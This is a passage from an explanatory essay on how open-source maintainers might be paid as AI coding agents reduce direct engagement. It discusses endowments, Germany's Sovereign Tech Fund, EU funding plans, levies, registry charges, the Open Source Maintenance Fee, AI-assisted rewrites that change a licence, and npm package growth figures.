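The founders want to raise $100 million within seven years. A fund that size would produce about as much each year as the Pledge does now. The fund has grown by only about 2% since March, when FOSS Force's calculations implied it held $752,000. The Endowment also accepts shares in private technology companies, which it can hold until the company is sold or goes public. Shares in one successful company could therefore add more than all the cash donations so far.

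A donor with $2 million could instead pay 20 maintainers for a year. The endowment is the better choice for a donor who cares as much about maintainers in 20 years as about those working today. It is a poor remedy for a sudden loss of income, because most of the money stays invested while maintainers decide whether to quit.

The Open Source Endowment has little to spend, so it planned to start with grants of about $5,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Its current budget covers seven such grants a year. Each might pay for a few weeks of overdue work, but would not cover a maintainer's living expenses. The endowment uses a data-driven model to look for projects that are both highly valuable and at high risk.

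In *Welcoming the Open Source Endowment*, Whitacre writes that the Endowment complements the Pledge. Pledge members are companies that pay maintainers now, while the Endowment's donors are mostly individuals who want to support open source in the long run, much as alumni support a university.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund

Whitacre's best example of tax funding is the Sovereign Tech Fund, through which the German government pays for work on open-source software that much other software relies on. Groh and Krakenbürger report in *The Sovereign Tech Fund* that it had invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies after two years. The average of roughly €390,000 per technology is enough to pay a small team for a year or more.

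Projects apply through the fund's website and must meet its criteria. heise's *More than funding* reports 500 applications totalling €114 million, almost five times what the fund had paid out by then. A government that wanted to spend more would have had plenty of candidates, though some may not have deserved public money. The fund has since become part of a larger Sovereign Tech Agency, which also runs a fellowship programme for individual maintainers.

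Politics can interrupt such funding even when politicians support it, as happened to the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2025. The German parliament's budget committee voted to provide almost €29 million for the fund and related programmes that year, about €4 million more than the government had planned, according to heise's *Budget 2025*. But parliament did not pass the budget before the next election. In *Applications Open*, the agency warned applicants that the government was working under a provisional budget and that decisions could take several months longer.

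The Endowment does not have this problem because no parliament votes on its budget, but it does depend on financial markets. The Pledge depends on how well its members' businesses are doing. A project with money from all three sources would be safer than one that relied on a single source, but most projects receive money from none of them.

### What the European Union has promised

OpenForum Europe, a Brussels organisation that promotes open technology, wants the European Union to set up a similar fund. According to FOSS Force's *Open source powers the world, but who should keep it running* (2025), the EU would contribute at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year, and member states and industry would add to it.

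A European sovereign tech fund would first identify the open-source software that Europe most depends on, then pay for its maintenance, security and improvement and for the wider community around it. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* describes two ways to organise it. The EU could create a central institution (the "moonshot" model), or a group of member states could provide the initial money and apply for more from the EU budget. The second option looks easier, because willing countries could start without waiting for the others. On 8 May 2026, OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* argued for the fund to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

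Less than four weeks later, the European Commission published its plans in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). *The EU Open Source Strategy* acknowledges that projects lack long-term funding and includes an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" for critical components. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, had asked for a European version of the German fund and regards its request as met. OSI reports that the Commission proposes to mobilise €2 billion over seven years.

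That is nearly six times the €350 million that OpenForum Europe wanted for maintainers, but the two figures are not comparable. Only part of the money would go to maintenance, because the strategy also covers new software, support for companies and the use of open source by public authorities. "Mobilise" can also include money that the Commission expects others to contribute.

The Commission was still working on the preparations in November. Benjamin Bögel, who advises its vice-president for technology, set out the next steps at a conference in Brussels on 16 November. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons Policy Summit 2026* (2026) reports that they include a catalogue of open-source products, guidance for public buyers and a toolkit for foundations, but not the maintenance instrument. The most relevant step for maintainers is a plan for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to identify the dependencies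 most at risk, which could help a future fund decide whom to pay.

Ten days later, the Commission proposed a much larger fund with a similar name, the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* that the fund is expected to total €50 billion and would buy large stakes in European technology companies to keep them in Europe. It might help a company that sells open-source software, but a volunteer who maintains a package has no shares for it to buy.

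### The case for compulsion

Together, the voluntary schemes raise a small fraction of what companies save by using open source. Hashimoto suspects that people will accept an amount as enough only if it is "forced, taxed". Critics can always say that a company should have donated more, whereas a tax would set the amount and apply to everyone.

A Pledge member with 100 developers pays at least $200,000 a year, while a competitor can use the same packages for free. Requiring both to pay would also remove this disadvantage.

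Voluntary funding is also concentrated in a few organizations. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million. Apache oversees many widely used projects, so the importance of their software alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A tax-funded body could fund projects that donors overlook, but it would first have to identify them.

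A government could tax AI companies specifically, on the grounds that their products reduce maintainers' income, but neither Koren and colleagues nor Whitacre proposes this. Whitacre comes closest with his proposed extra line on cloud invoices, which he describes as the form of social validation that would feel most like taxation. Germany's fund uses general public money, so AI companies pay no special share of it.

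A 1% levy on $10 billion of income from AI coding tools would raise $100 million, more than 20 times what Pledge members paid in the past year. An endowment would need $2 billion to produce the same amount. To avoid paying for fake downloads, the government could give the money to an agency like Germany's instead of dividing it according to measured use. The AI companies would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers.

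The harder problem is that maintainers live all over the world, while governments have to justify their spending to their own voters. One of the EU strategy's main aims is to promote European alternatives to foreign products. A package maintained in Brazil may be as important to European companies as one maintained in Berlin, but funding it would be harder to defend in a budget debate. International funding would share the cost more fairly but would take much longer to negotiate.

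A tax break would be a milder measure. OSI asked the Commission to advise member states on letting companies deduct their open-source contributions as research and development. The strategy does not include this proposal. A deduction would make giving cheaper for companies that already want to give, but it would not require others to contribute.

### Who gets the money

Well-known projects have an advantage when a fund does not measure use. Pledge members tend to know the software their own developers work with directly. An application process favours maintainers who have time to write a proposal, which the most overworked ones may not. The Endowment's model could find a neglected package that nobody nominated, if the data show how many other programs rely on it.

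Having several funds reduces the damage from bad choices. The 37 Pledge members decide separately, so one can support a project that the other 36 have missed. A single large fund can study the whole of open source more thoroughly, but if its method misses a kind of project, no project of that kind gets money. Publishing the criteria and the list of recipients would at least let outsiders spot the gaps.

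Packages that do not exist yet are harder to help because they have no users, dependents or record of security problems. They will not appear in a data model or in a company's check of its dependencies. This is a serious limitation if the main danger is that developers will no longer start projects, as the economists fear.

Supporting existing packages can still encourage new ones, because a dependable fund for successful packages would raise what developers expect to earn from a new project. At present, the effect must be tiny. The German fund's first €23.5 million went to a little over 60 technologies, so a developer with a new idea could not count on receiving any. Split evenly among the nearly 400,000 projects that other projects depend on, the money would have come to about €59 each.

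Public money can also pay for new work directly. The EU has funded many open-source projects through its Next Generation Internet programme, which the Commission plans to expand under the name Open Internet Stack. But in the economists' model, start-up grants alone do not increase the number of shared packages. A project started with a grant also needs someone to maintain it after the grant ends. Bögel wants to "turn projects into products", which would give some of them customers, but many useful packages are too small to become products.

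### After the attacks of autumn 2026

In October, two serious flaws in PHP showed how little money some critical software has behind it. PHP is a programming language that may underpin up to 70% of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline on 21 October while they installed the fixes. Donations and grants fund the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. It has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, its director, Elizabeth Barron, said in the interview *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026).

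More money might have brought the fix sooner. An outside security audit had pointed to one of the flaws in 2024, but work on it stopped and restarted for months. The foundation gave three reasons for the delay. Nobody knew of a way for attackers to use the flaw to run their own code on a server. The few developers who knew that part of the code well had many other duties, which extra staff could have eased. The security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on a solution because each option risked breaking other software or creating new problems. Funding could have paid for testing the options, but it would not have settled that disagreement.

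Ten more full-time engineers at $100,000 each would cost $1 million a year. That is less than a quarter of what Pledge members paid in the past year, but the Endowment would need $20 million to provide it. New engineers would also need time to learn a codebase that is three decades old. Gemma Carolillo, a Commission official, made a similar point at the Brussels conference when she said "we cannot buy resilience". A standing fund can keep experienced people in place before an emergency, so that projects don't have to look for them afterwards.

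The appeals that followed were mainly to companies. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation asked businesses that run on PHP to pay for the language's security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a broader appeal in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), urging corporations to contribute both money and people to open-source projects.

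More scares followed in November over the programming language Java and the widely used web server NGINX. An AI-assisted attack also knocked out internal services at EU institutions. In a Politico Europe article excerpted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026), some people in the field hoped the attacks would prompt an intervention, but many doubted it. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, feared people would not care enough to act.

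So far, there is no clear sign that the attacks have led governments to pay maintainers more. The EU announced its maintenance instrument in June, more than four months before the PHP emergency, and the new equity fund is for companies.

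## Charging for access, participation or a licence

Without a tax, projects and registries can still charge companies for things they need, such as reliable downloads, finished releases or permission to use the code. Vaughan-Nichols, who compares donations to a tip jar, wants payment to become an ordinary cost of doing business. In his March 2026 column for The Register, he argues that the code should stay free but that companies "perpetually downloading terabytes" of it should pay for access.

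### Who does the downloading

His figures come from Brian Fox, chief technology officer of Sonatype, which runs Maven Central. Fox found that fewer than 1% of internet addresses account for 82% of its demand, and that about 80% of the traffic comes from the largest cloud providers' infrastructure. That infrastructure also runs customers' software, including build servers that can download every dependency again each time a program changes, so the providers themselves do not necessarily use most of the packages. A registry would have to identify the customer behind a download before billing for it.

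Much of the traffic is waste. *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026) describes a department store whose 60 developers generated more traffic than all the world's cable modem users, because misconfigured builds bypassed the store's own repository. Fox also saw large organisations download the same 10,000 components a million times a month.

A fee per download would end most of this waste but would then raise little money. If a registry charged a hundredth of a cent per download, a company that downloaded 10,000 components a million times each in a month would owe $1 million. If the company kept local copies, it would need to download each component only once and would owe $1. The registry would have less traffic to handle but almost nothing to share with maintainers.

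Alpha-Omega's co-founder, Michael Winser, went through several kinds of charge at FOSDEM 2026, an open-source conference in Brussels. Winser expected users to find a way round each of them:

| What the registry charges for | How users could avoid paying |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Keep local copies |
| Each package, once | Copy it from someone who has paid |
| A subscription | Share an account |
| Publishing | Set up a separate registry |
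| Extra features for large companies | Do without them, as they do now |

Winser also rejects the idea that bandwidth is the main problem. The network company Fastly donates PyPI's bandwidth. Registries lack money for security features and the people to build them. He wants companies to pay for this out of their operating budgets rather than their donation budgets.

### What registries charge for now

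In September 2025, eight organisations that run or support registries called for new funding in an open letter, republished as Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). They suggested keeping general use free, selling better performance or reliability to heavy users, and charging for extras such as usage statistics. A second letter, published by OpenSSF in May 2026, asked commercial users to become paying customers. It put the cost of running the registries, including labour, at millions of dollars a year.

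In September 2026, OpenSSF's governing board replied in *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) that its companies "intend to participate" as enterprise customers. *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) lists GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype among the signatories.

Some registries already charge. The Eclipse Foundation sells a managed version of Open VSX, its registry of extensions for code editors, to companies that need guaranteed service levels, according to Sonatype's *Open Publishing, Commercial Scale*. Maven Central charges some publishers but does not charge downloaders. According to Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits*, an organisation has needed a paid plan since 1 October if any package it publishes has a "commercial nature". Organisations that repeatedly exceed the limits on publishing volume also have to pay,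 unless Sonatype grants an exception. Ordinary community projects still publish for free.

Sonatype's *Clarifying Maven Central Publisher Tiers and Commercial Use* (2026) defines a commercial package as one that supports the adoption, integration or operation of the publisher's commercial product or service. An open-source package can meet this definition, so the charge can fall on maintainers who fund their free code by selling something alongside it. A Java equivalent of Tailwind Labs, for example, might have to pay the registry.

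Sonatype first based its prices on publishing volume, but dropped this approach because the number of files reflects how a project is built more than its commercial value. Sonatype's *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro* (2026) explains that the company also wanted to avoid pricing by downloads, which publishers cannot control, but many commercial publishers expected download-based pricing.

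Some publishers will leave, as Winser predicted. While the limits were still advisory, Codename One, which makes a tool for building mobile apps in Java, reported publishing 2.12 GB and 19,962 files, when the guidelines were 80 MB and 1,000 files. It began moving its packages to its own storage to avoid passing the cost on to its users.

None of these charges automatically pays the people who write the packages. According to the 2025 letter, revenue from paying customers would free up donations, which foundations could then spend on maintainers. That could happen at the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. But Sonatype supports Maven Central and GitHub supports npm, and neither company would have to pass its savings on to the maintainers whose packages it hosts.

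Seldo (2026) proposes in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* that registries charge companies and automatically pass part of the money to maintainers. Seldo is the pen name of Laurie Voss, who spent five years at npm. A registry has more leverage than a single maintainer because nearly every company that builds software already uses one. But it would need a way to divide the money, and download counts, one possible measure, are easy to inflate.

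### Paying for the finished release

A project can also charge its users directly. In 2025, WiX Toolset, a free set of tools for making Windows installers, became the first project to adopt the Open Source Maintenance Fee. Rob Mensching, who leads WiX, designed the fee. On its sponsorship page, WiX asks organisations that earn revenue to pay $10, $40 or $60 a month, depending on their size.

*Open Source Maintenance Fee*, published by Mensching's company, FireGiant, requires only organisations with more than $10,000 in annual revenue to pay. Mensching (2026) explains in *Open Source Maintenance Fee v1.1* that he added this threshold because a new business using a dozen fee-charging projects could have owed more than it earned.

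WiX's source code remains open source, and the fee covers the ready-to-run versions that the project compiles and publishes. Revenue-earning users must also pay to open issues, the public reports in which users describe bugs or ask for changes. According to AboutCode's copy of the standard agreement, a company that does not pay can lose access to the project's releases but may still compile the code itself or get a compiled copy elsewhere. Customers who already pay the maintainers for support are exempt.

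With WiX 6, Mensching relied on telling people about the fee. Critics said this would fail without enforcement. In *Eduforcement* (2026), Mensching concludes that both sides were right, because users need "just enough friction" to notice the fee. WiX 7 therefore prompts them to accept the agreement by adding a short setting to their project or typing a command. The setting is the same for everyone, so a company can accept the agreement without having paid.

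Mensching (2026) reports in *WiX Toolset surpasses 300 sponsors* that the number of sponsors tripled from 99 to 304 in the eight months to June 2026. He had scheduled the first release candidate of WiX 7 for February, midway through that period. The timing fits his view that friction helps, although word of the fee was also spreading. If every sponsor pays one of the three standard rates, WiX receives between about $36,000 and $219,000 a year. The lower amount would not cover a full-time programmer's salary in most rich countries, but the higher amount might cover two.

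A compulsory fee also helps employees who already want their company to pay, because it gives them a bill to submit. Mensching (2025), in *Open Source Maintenance Fee two months in*, writes that purchasing departments usually refused to pay for anything the company could get for free.

In July 2026, a much more widely used package, Polly, adopted the fee. Polly helps programs on Microsoft's .NET platform recover from failures such as a lost connection, and has more than 2 billion downloads. *Introducing the Open Source Maintenance Fee for Polly* (Hulen, 2026) sets the price at $20 a month for any company that earns at least $20,000 from products that use Polly. Paying does not entitle a company to support or guaranteed bug fixes. If Polly had as many paying companies as WiX has sponsors, it would collect about $73,000 a year.

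Some .NET programmers reacted angrily. Stannard, in *The .NET OSS Relicensing Panic Is an Incentives Problem*, describes users who would rather build and host their own copies than pay $20 a month. He finds this absurd, since they would also have to keep those copies up to date. But he agrees with the critics that the difference between the fee and a paid licence is more legal than practical. Under either, a company that cannot use the published release has extra work to do. The .NET Foundation, which supports open-source projects on the platform, takes no position.

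The fee seems small partly because so few projects charge it. If a company's software used 280 packages and each charged $10 a month, the company would owe $33,600 a year and have to approve 280 payments. Some of the money would also go to the projects' own dependencies. Under Open Source Maintenance Fee's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a project that charges the fee must pay any fees its dependencies charge if it earns enough revenue.

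### When an agent installs the package

The fee is due whether or not anyone visits the project. If an agent installs Polly for a company above the revenue threshold, the company owes the fee even if nobody there reads the documentation or opens an issue. In principle, AI-mediated users therefore bring in as much money as direct ones.

In practice, someone at the company has to learn that the fee exists. An agent could add the WiX 7 setting while writing the rest of a project file, and the user might never see the agreement. Agents could also make the fee easier to avoid legally, because compiling a package from its source code is routine work for them.

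If the fee were a maintainer's only reward, AI-mediated users would have to pay it at least 84% as often as direct users to sustain entry, or 35% as often to keep users as well off as before. An AI platform could help by ending each session with a list of any fees due. That would also protect its customers from breaking an agreement they had never read.

### Post-Open

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition in 1997, wants to charge for the software itself. Slashdot's *Is It Time For Open Source to Start Charging For Access?* outlines his plan for a non-profit corporation that would develop and license a "Post Open Collection" of software and distribute the licence fees to its developers. The corporation would also provide user support and documentation, use hardware to authenticate developers, and help with government compliance and lobbying.

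A company could buy one licence for the whole collection instead of making separate arrangements with hundreds of projects. It would also get support, which few volunteers can promise. The corporation would be close to what Vaughan-Nichols asks for, an organisation that passes money from big business to individual programmers. But it would have to decide how much to pay each developer, which raises many of the same difficulties as revenue sharing by AI platforms.

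Getting started would be even harder, because companies have little reason to pay until the collection contains packages they need, and maintainers have little reason to join until companies pay. A popular package could not simply move into the collection, because anyone could keep using and developing its last open-source version. One Slashdot commenter expected companies to do a risk analysis of any paid contract, and a maintainer who promises only best efforts to fail it. Perens's corporation would offer support, so it should do better than a lone maintainer.

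Companies that replaced an open-source licence with a more restrictive one have often regretted it. Seldo's examples include the search engine Elasticsearch, the infrastructure tool Terraform and the database Redis. In each case, other developers continued the last open version as a rival project, or fork. Elasticsearch and Redis later returned to open-source licences. Seldo concludes that nobody has managed to charge for a licence while competing with a competently run fork.

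Stannard's counterexample is IdentityServer, a .NET package for handling logins, which he says has been very successful commercially since it changed its licence. Elasticsearch may have fared differently because Amazon sold its own hosted version and had the engineers to maintain a fork. The maintainers of a specialised package can probably charge more safely if no company of Amazon's size needs a free version.

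### Selling something besides the code

The economists describe income from enterprise licences, access fees and services as partial insurance. If such income made up half of a maintainer's original reward, and AI-mediated users contributed nothing to the other half, the maintainer would keep 65% of the reward at 70% adoption. That is above the 55% needed to keep users as well off as before, but well below the 89% needed to sustain entry. The number of shared packages would fall by 35%.

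JasperFx, a small .NET company, combines several of these sources of income. In *The “Open Core” Model for Sustainable OSS Development in .NET*, Miller (2026) promises that the company's main packages, Marten and Wolverine, will remain free. The company sells consulting, support agreements and a commercial tool called CritterWatch. It also sells "AI Skills" for its packages, so AI-mediated users can become customers if they learn that the product exists.

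Hosting may benefit even more from agents. Joost summarises the developer Dries Buytaert's argument that AI is moving value away from code and documentation and towards running the software. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, gives the example of Supabase, an open-source database platform that also offers hosting. AI tools create more than 60% of its new databases. For a business like this, the vibe discount could be close to zero, or even negative if agents bring in customers it would not otherwise have had. A package that formats dates cannot earn money this way because it has nothing to host.

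Stannard, who runs a company based on the .NET package Akka.NET, advises businesses to buy support from important projects before those projects start charging for the code. In return, a customer could ask for a written promise that its licence terms will not change while it keeps paying. He argues that maintainers with such contracts are less likely to change the terms for everyone, because they could lose those customers.

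### Closing the source

Cal.com, an open-source alternative to the scheduling service Calendly, closed its source in April 2026, citing security. Bleasel quotes the company as saying that, because AI tools can scan code for flaws, publishing the code was "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Cal.com left a smaller open version without team features, automated workflows or single sign-on. A few days later, the company behind the forum software Discourse rejected this reasoning and announced that Discourse would stay open.

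A closed application, such as a scheduling tool, can still sell subscriptions because customers don't need its code to book a meeting. Closing a package that other programs build on is riskier, since programmers may replace it if they can no longer inspect or change it. Closing the source may save a company, but it leaves the public with one fewer open-source package, which is the loss the economists want to prevent.

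A suggestion in February to move the tests for the drawing tool tldraw into a private repository raised a different concern. Tests specify what a program should do in thousands of situations, so an agent can use them to check a copy it is building. Steve Ruiz, who runs tldraw, later said the suggestion was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public. In October, however, the developer Theo Browne used agents to translate the TypeScript compiler into another programming language, and the result passes nearly all of the compiler's tests.

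### What a rebuild costs

A project cannot keep charging customers more than it would cost them to replace it. Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js in a week. An employee of Neon, a database company, copied Neon's management console in about half a day for around $100.

Danjou (2026), in *Open Source Is Getting Used to Death*, expects a "rebuild reflex" to spread. He writes that five years ago nobody sensible would have written their own package for reading dates or compressing files, but now it might be a weekend project. He anticipates the objection that writing code is not the same as maintaining it, but argues that AI also fixes bugs and handles unusual cases, which lowers the software's lifetime cost.

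Cloudflare's copy, vinext, offers some support to both sides. In vinext's first week, Vercel, which owns Next.js, reported seven vulnerabilities in it. Another group, Hacktron, found 24, including one that leaked session data between requests. Those flaws did not end the project. Cloudflare has since released version 1.0 and recommends it as the default way to run Next.js on its platform. But vinext still depends on the Next.js team, because its agents follow changes to Next.js every day, and Vercel pays that team from its hosting business.

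Stannard doubts that customers could maintain their own version of something as complex as Akka.NET. He spent more than 70 hours on one bug that had been in every version of a component since 2015 and could silently corrupt data. Ordinary tests did not reproduce it, so he had to build an experiment to trigger it. Judging by Akka.NET's installations, he also thinks AI is sending more users to established packages. In Amplifying's tests of simpler tasks, however, a newer Claude model wrote its own code about twice as often as an older one. Both can be true if agents replace small utilities but keep installing complicated systems.

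The price also affects whether a company pays for a package or builds its own. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, Polly's annual fee of $240 buys 2.4 hours. To save money by replacing Polly, a company would have to write, check and update its own version in less time than that each year. A $5,000 licence would buy 50 hours, which may be more than enough to replace a simple package. A low fee therefore gives companies less reason to build a replacement, but it requires many of them to pay. At $10 a month, a maintainer needs about 833 companies to earn $100,000 a year.

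The limit becomes much tighter if one company publishes its rebuilt version, because every other customer can then switch without rebuilding the software themselves. The original maintainers would have to rely on customers trusting them to keep the software secure and up to date. That trust can be worth a great deal. Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, and Bleasel concludes that it paid for the people, since Bun had no revenue and its licence already let Anthropic copy the code for free.

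### Can a rewrite escape the licence?

A licence covers a program's code, not what the program does. Programmers have long used this distinction to copy software legally through "clean-room" development, in which one team describes what the software does and another, which has never seen the original code, writes a new version from the description. This separation is hard to establish when an AI model writes the new version, because the model may have been trained on the original code.

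The test case so far is chardet, a Python package that detects a text file's character encoding. In March 2026 its maintainer rewrote it with Claude and changed its licence from the LGPL to the much more permissive MIT licence. The LGPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that this was not a clean-room rewrite. Bleasel reports that Richard Fontana, an open-source lawyer, saw no basis for keeping the LGPL, and that Heather Meeker thinks he is probably right. No court has ruled on the question.

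If Fontana is right, Perens's plan has a serious weakness, because a company could have an agent rewrite the parts of the collection it needed instead of paying for a licence. The Maintenance Fee would be less affected, because it already lets companies compile the source for free and depends on the convenience of the finished release. If Pilgrim is right, paid licences would offer more protection, but a maintainer would still have to discover the copying and sue, which few could afford.

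Stricter open-source licences would not solve the problem either. In *Why agentic coding changes everything for the open-source craft and maintainership*, jmmv, a developer with almost 30 years in open source, considers adopting the AGPL, which requires companies that modify a program and offer it over a network to share their changes. But a rival could comply and still use agents to add features faster than the original maintainer can review them. The maintainer could legally use all of the rival's code but might still lose users to the rival.

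## Whether the diagnosis is right, and whether money would help

Every scheme for paying maintainers assumes that AI is taking away something they need and that money can make up for it. Experienced open-source developers dispute parts of this. Two well-known projects also stopped paying outsiders for contributions in 2026, because AI had changed the kind of contributions the money attracted.

### A way of developing software

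Whitacre objects that "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" confuses open source with a business model. To him, open source is a way for a community to develop software together, closer to exchanging gifts than to trading in a market. A company like Tailwind Labs subsidises an open-source project with other income. If that income stops, the project loses its subsidy, but open source has not died. Tailwind's later history partly supports him. The company stopped selling its products to new customers, but the framework is still open source and Shopify now pays its developers.

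This is a fair criticism of the paper's title. The argument assumes only that fewer people start and share projects when they get less out of doing so, which can be true even if open source is not a business. Koren and colleagues describe the paper as a call to action, not a "doom prophecy".

Whitacre's definition also points to a different danger, because a community needs people who turn up, learn the code and review each other's work. Staltz (2026) writes in *AI Has Taken Over Open Source* that projects used to label easy tasks "good first issue" to attract new programmers, but the label now often attracts people who pass the task to an agent. Bleasel notes that a growing number of maintainers have stopped accepting pull requests, the code changes that outsiders propose. Geerling writes in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that GitHub has added a setting to turn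 them off. He manages more than 300 projects and has seen more poor AI-written pull requests in them.

In February, Whitacre expected new tools from GitHub and others to reduce this problem "relatively soon". Nine months later, *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) from ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, described AI-generated pull requests as "now dominating the project". Evidence from one project isn't conclusive, but if open source is a community, losing human contributors may harm it more than losing sales.

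AI also strengthens one of the original reasons for sharing code, which is that users can change it. Bleasel recalls that in 1980 Richard Stallman, then at MIT, could not get the source code for his laboratory's new Xerox printer, so he could not change its software to tell people when their jobs were done, as he had with the old printer. For decades, the freedom to change a program mattered mainly to people who could program. Bleasel cites Willison's argument that AI makes this freedom practical for everyone else, because they can ask an agent to fix their own copy. But someone who has fixed a private copy has less reason to report the bug, so the maintainer may never hear about the problem or the solution.

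### Rewards that were never money

Most maintainers never earned anything from people who visited their documentation. Tidelift's 2024 survey found that 60% were unpaid. Danjou cites Nadia Eghbal's 2020 book *Working in Public*, which described thousands of users for every contributor. On this view, AI cannot take away much engagement from a typical project because it had little to begin with.

Koren and colleagues can answer that they define the reward broadly, to include reputation, job opportunities and being discovered by other developers, so an unpaid maintainer can still lose something. But a broad definition makes it harder to assume that users who reach a package through AI bring its maintainer nothing. Koren and colleagues list downloads among the things that build a developer's reputation, and an agent's installation counts as a download. A job applicant can point to a package with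 a million weekly downloads whether people or agents installed it.

Suppose half of a maintainer's reward is money from direct users and the other half is reputation, and half of the reputation survives when a user switches to an agent. The maintainer then loses 75% of the reward from that user, so the vibe discount, ρ, is 0.75 instead of 1. At 70% adoption, the maintainer keeps 47.5% of the original reward, and users are about 10% worse off than before AI, according to the paper's equations. If the whole reward were reputation, and half survived, the maintainer would keep 65%. Users would be about 14% better off than before AI, although developers would start about a third fewer projects.

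The diagnosis depends partly on whether employers and other programmers keep treating downloads as a sign of skill. They may trust download counts less as automated installations become more common.

Danjou complains that the economists leave out people who write software because they want to. He has worked on open source for more than 20 years and writes that "a lot of open source ran on ego", which he means as a compliment. People started projects because they were proud of them, and kept going because others used the software and told them it was good. Danjou doesn't think pride and praise will protect open source from AI. If an agent uses a package without mentioning it, the maintainer may never learn that anyone found it useful.

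His example is Michael Still, who maintained a package called pngtools for 25 years and could not explain what he got in return "apart from the occasional dopamine hit". This can support either side. Perhaps others will also carry on with very little encouragement, as he did. Or perhaps that encouragement was what kept him going, and AI will take it away from the next maintainer.

The model can be used to estimate roughly how much these motives would have to matter. Bleasel describes developers who share code "just for the love of the game" and expect nothing back. Their satisfaction resembles α, the share of the reward that does not depend on how people use the software. At 70% adoption, with AI-mediated users contributing nothing, α would have to be about 35% to keep users as well off as before, and 84% to sustain entry. Nobody has measured α. The comparison is imperfect because every part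 of the reward in the model grows with the number of users, whereas the pleasure of writing a program may not.

### Can a payment replace recognition?

In the model, a large enough payment can always make up for lost recognition. Danjou does not discuss this assumption, but he argues that agents that submit changes and sort bug reports cannot replace "the human who cared enough to read your code". A payment calculated from a usage log would not replace that person either.

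Payments to small projects would probably be too small to motivate many maintainers. Suppose a package has 50 users, 35 of whom use it through an agent. If each direct user was worth $1 a year to the maintainer, a scheme designed to keep new packages coming would pay about $29 a year for the 35 agent users. Few people would maintain a package for $29, but some might do it for the thanks of 50 users. An agent that named the packages it used could do more for such a maintainer than a small payment.

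Larger payments, by contrast, let a maintainer work fewer hours at another job or hand some of the maintenance to someone else. This helps even a maintainer who started the project for pleasure, because dealing with other people's bug reports is often less enjoyable than writing the first version. A developer deciding whether to start a project doesn't have that work yet and may care more about being noticed.

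### OpenClaw and projects nobody has heard of

Whitacre goes further and argues that vibe coding accelerates open source. His main example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that Peter Steinberger built by vibe coding and released under an open-source licence. By late February 2026, after three months, it was the 14th most popular project on GitHub and had more stars than the official copy of Linux there. People were organising meetups about it, and Steinberger was putting it into a foundation instead of building a business around it.

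Whitacre also argues that AI lets good developers make contributions they would never otherwise have had time for. Linux creator Linus Torvalds, Python creator Guido van Rossum and Tailwind's Adam Wathan have all started using coding agents.

OpenClaw shows that a vibe-coded project can attract a huge community, but people choose to install it because they have heard of it. By contrast, an AI agent can install a date-handling package for a user who never learns its name. Koren was concerned about small projects that cannot find their first users. In the economists' model, the best projects are still worth sharing even if the reward falls sharply, so OpenClaw could succeed while many smaller projects never got started.

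Its early popularity also cannot show how well people will maintain the code that AI writes. In The Wall Street Journal's *Vibe-Coded AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code* (2026), two engineers who built OpenClaw's core say they do not expect software to last when people make it by prompting an AI and skip the hard work of design and testing.

### Many more new packages

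The best evidence for Whitacre's side comes from Socket, a security company that copies and analyses the packages in public registries. Staltz, who works there, counted npm packages by month of first publication. He separately counted packages with at least 100 downloads a week, to leave out abandoned and fake ones.

| npm packages by month of creation | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All new packages | About 40,000 | About 100,000 |
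| With at least 100 weekly downloads | About 3,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Share of all new packages with a long dash in the introductory file | About 5% | About 30% |

Staltz used the long dash as a sign of AI writing because coding assistants use it unusually often. By his figures, new packages with long dashes rose from about 2,000 to 30,000 a month, which accounts for nearly half of the total increase of 60,000. AI may well have helped with many of the others, but the dash test can't identify them.

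More new packages would fit the economists' prediction if hardly anyone downloaded them. In their short-run case, where only developers use AI, developers start about 16% more projects at 70% adoption. The number worth sharing stays the same, so a larger proportion of projects never find users.

The increase in packages with at least 100 weekly downloads is harder to reconcile with the model. If those downloads represent real users, the number of useful new packages more than tripled, whereas the model predicts that it would stay level or fall. The most likely explanation is that AI has also made sharing easier, by writing documentation and preparing releases. In the model, AI reduces the cost of building software, but the cost of sharing it, τ, stays constant.

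In the model, the number of shared packages is inversely proportional to τ. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 packages would require τ to fall by 70% if the reward per user had not changed, or by 91% if the reward had also fallen by 70%. With an unchanged reward, the average quality of shared packages would be about 30% lower, but users would be nearly 60% better off because they would have more packages to choose from. Such a gain would be a strong objection to the paper's pessimism.

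There are several reasons not to accept it yet. One hundred downloads a week is a low threshold because registry mirrors and automated analysis tools also download packages. Staltz accepts that some of the new packages may have artificially inflated download counts. He also used recent downloads to decide which packages to count, so a package from mid-2025 had to keep its users for most of a year to be included, while one from spring 2026 had to keep them for only a few weeks.

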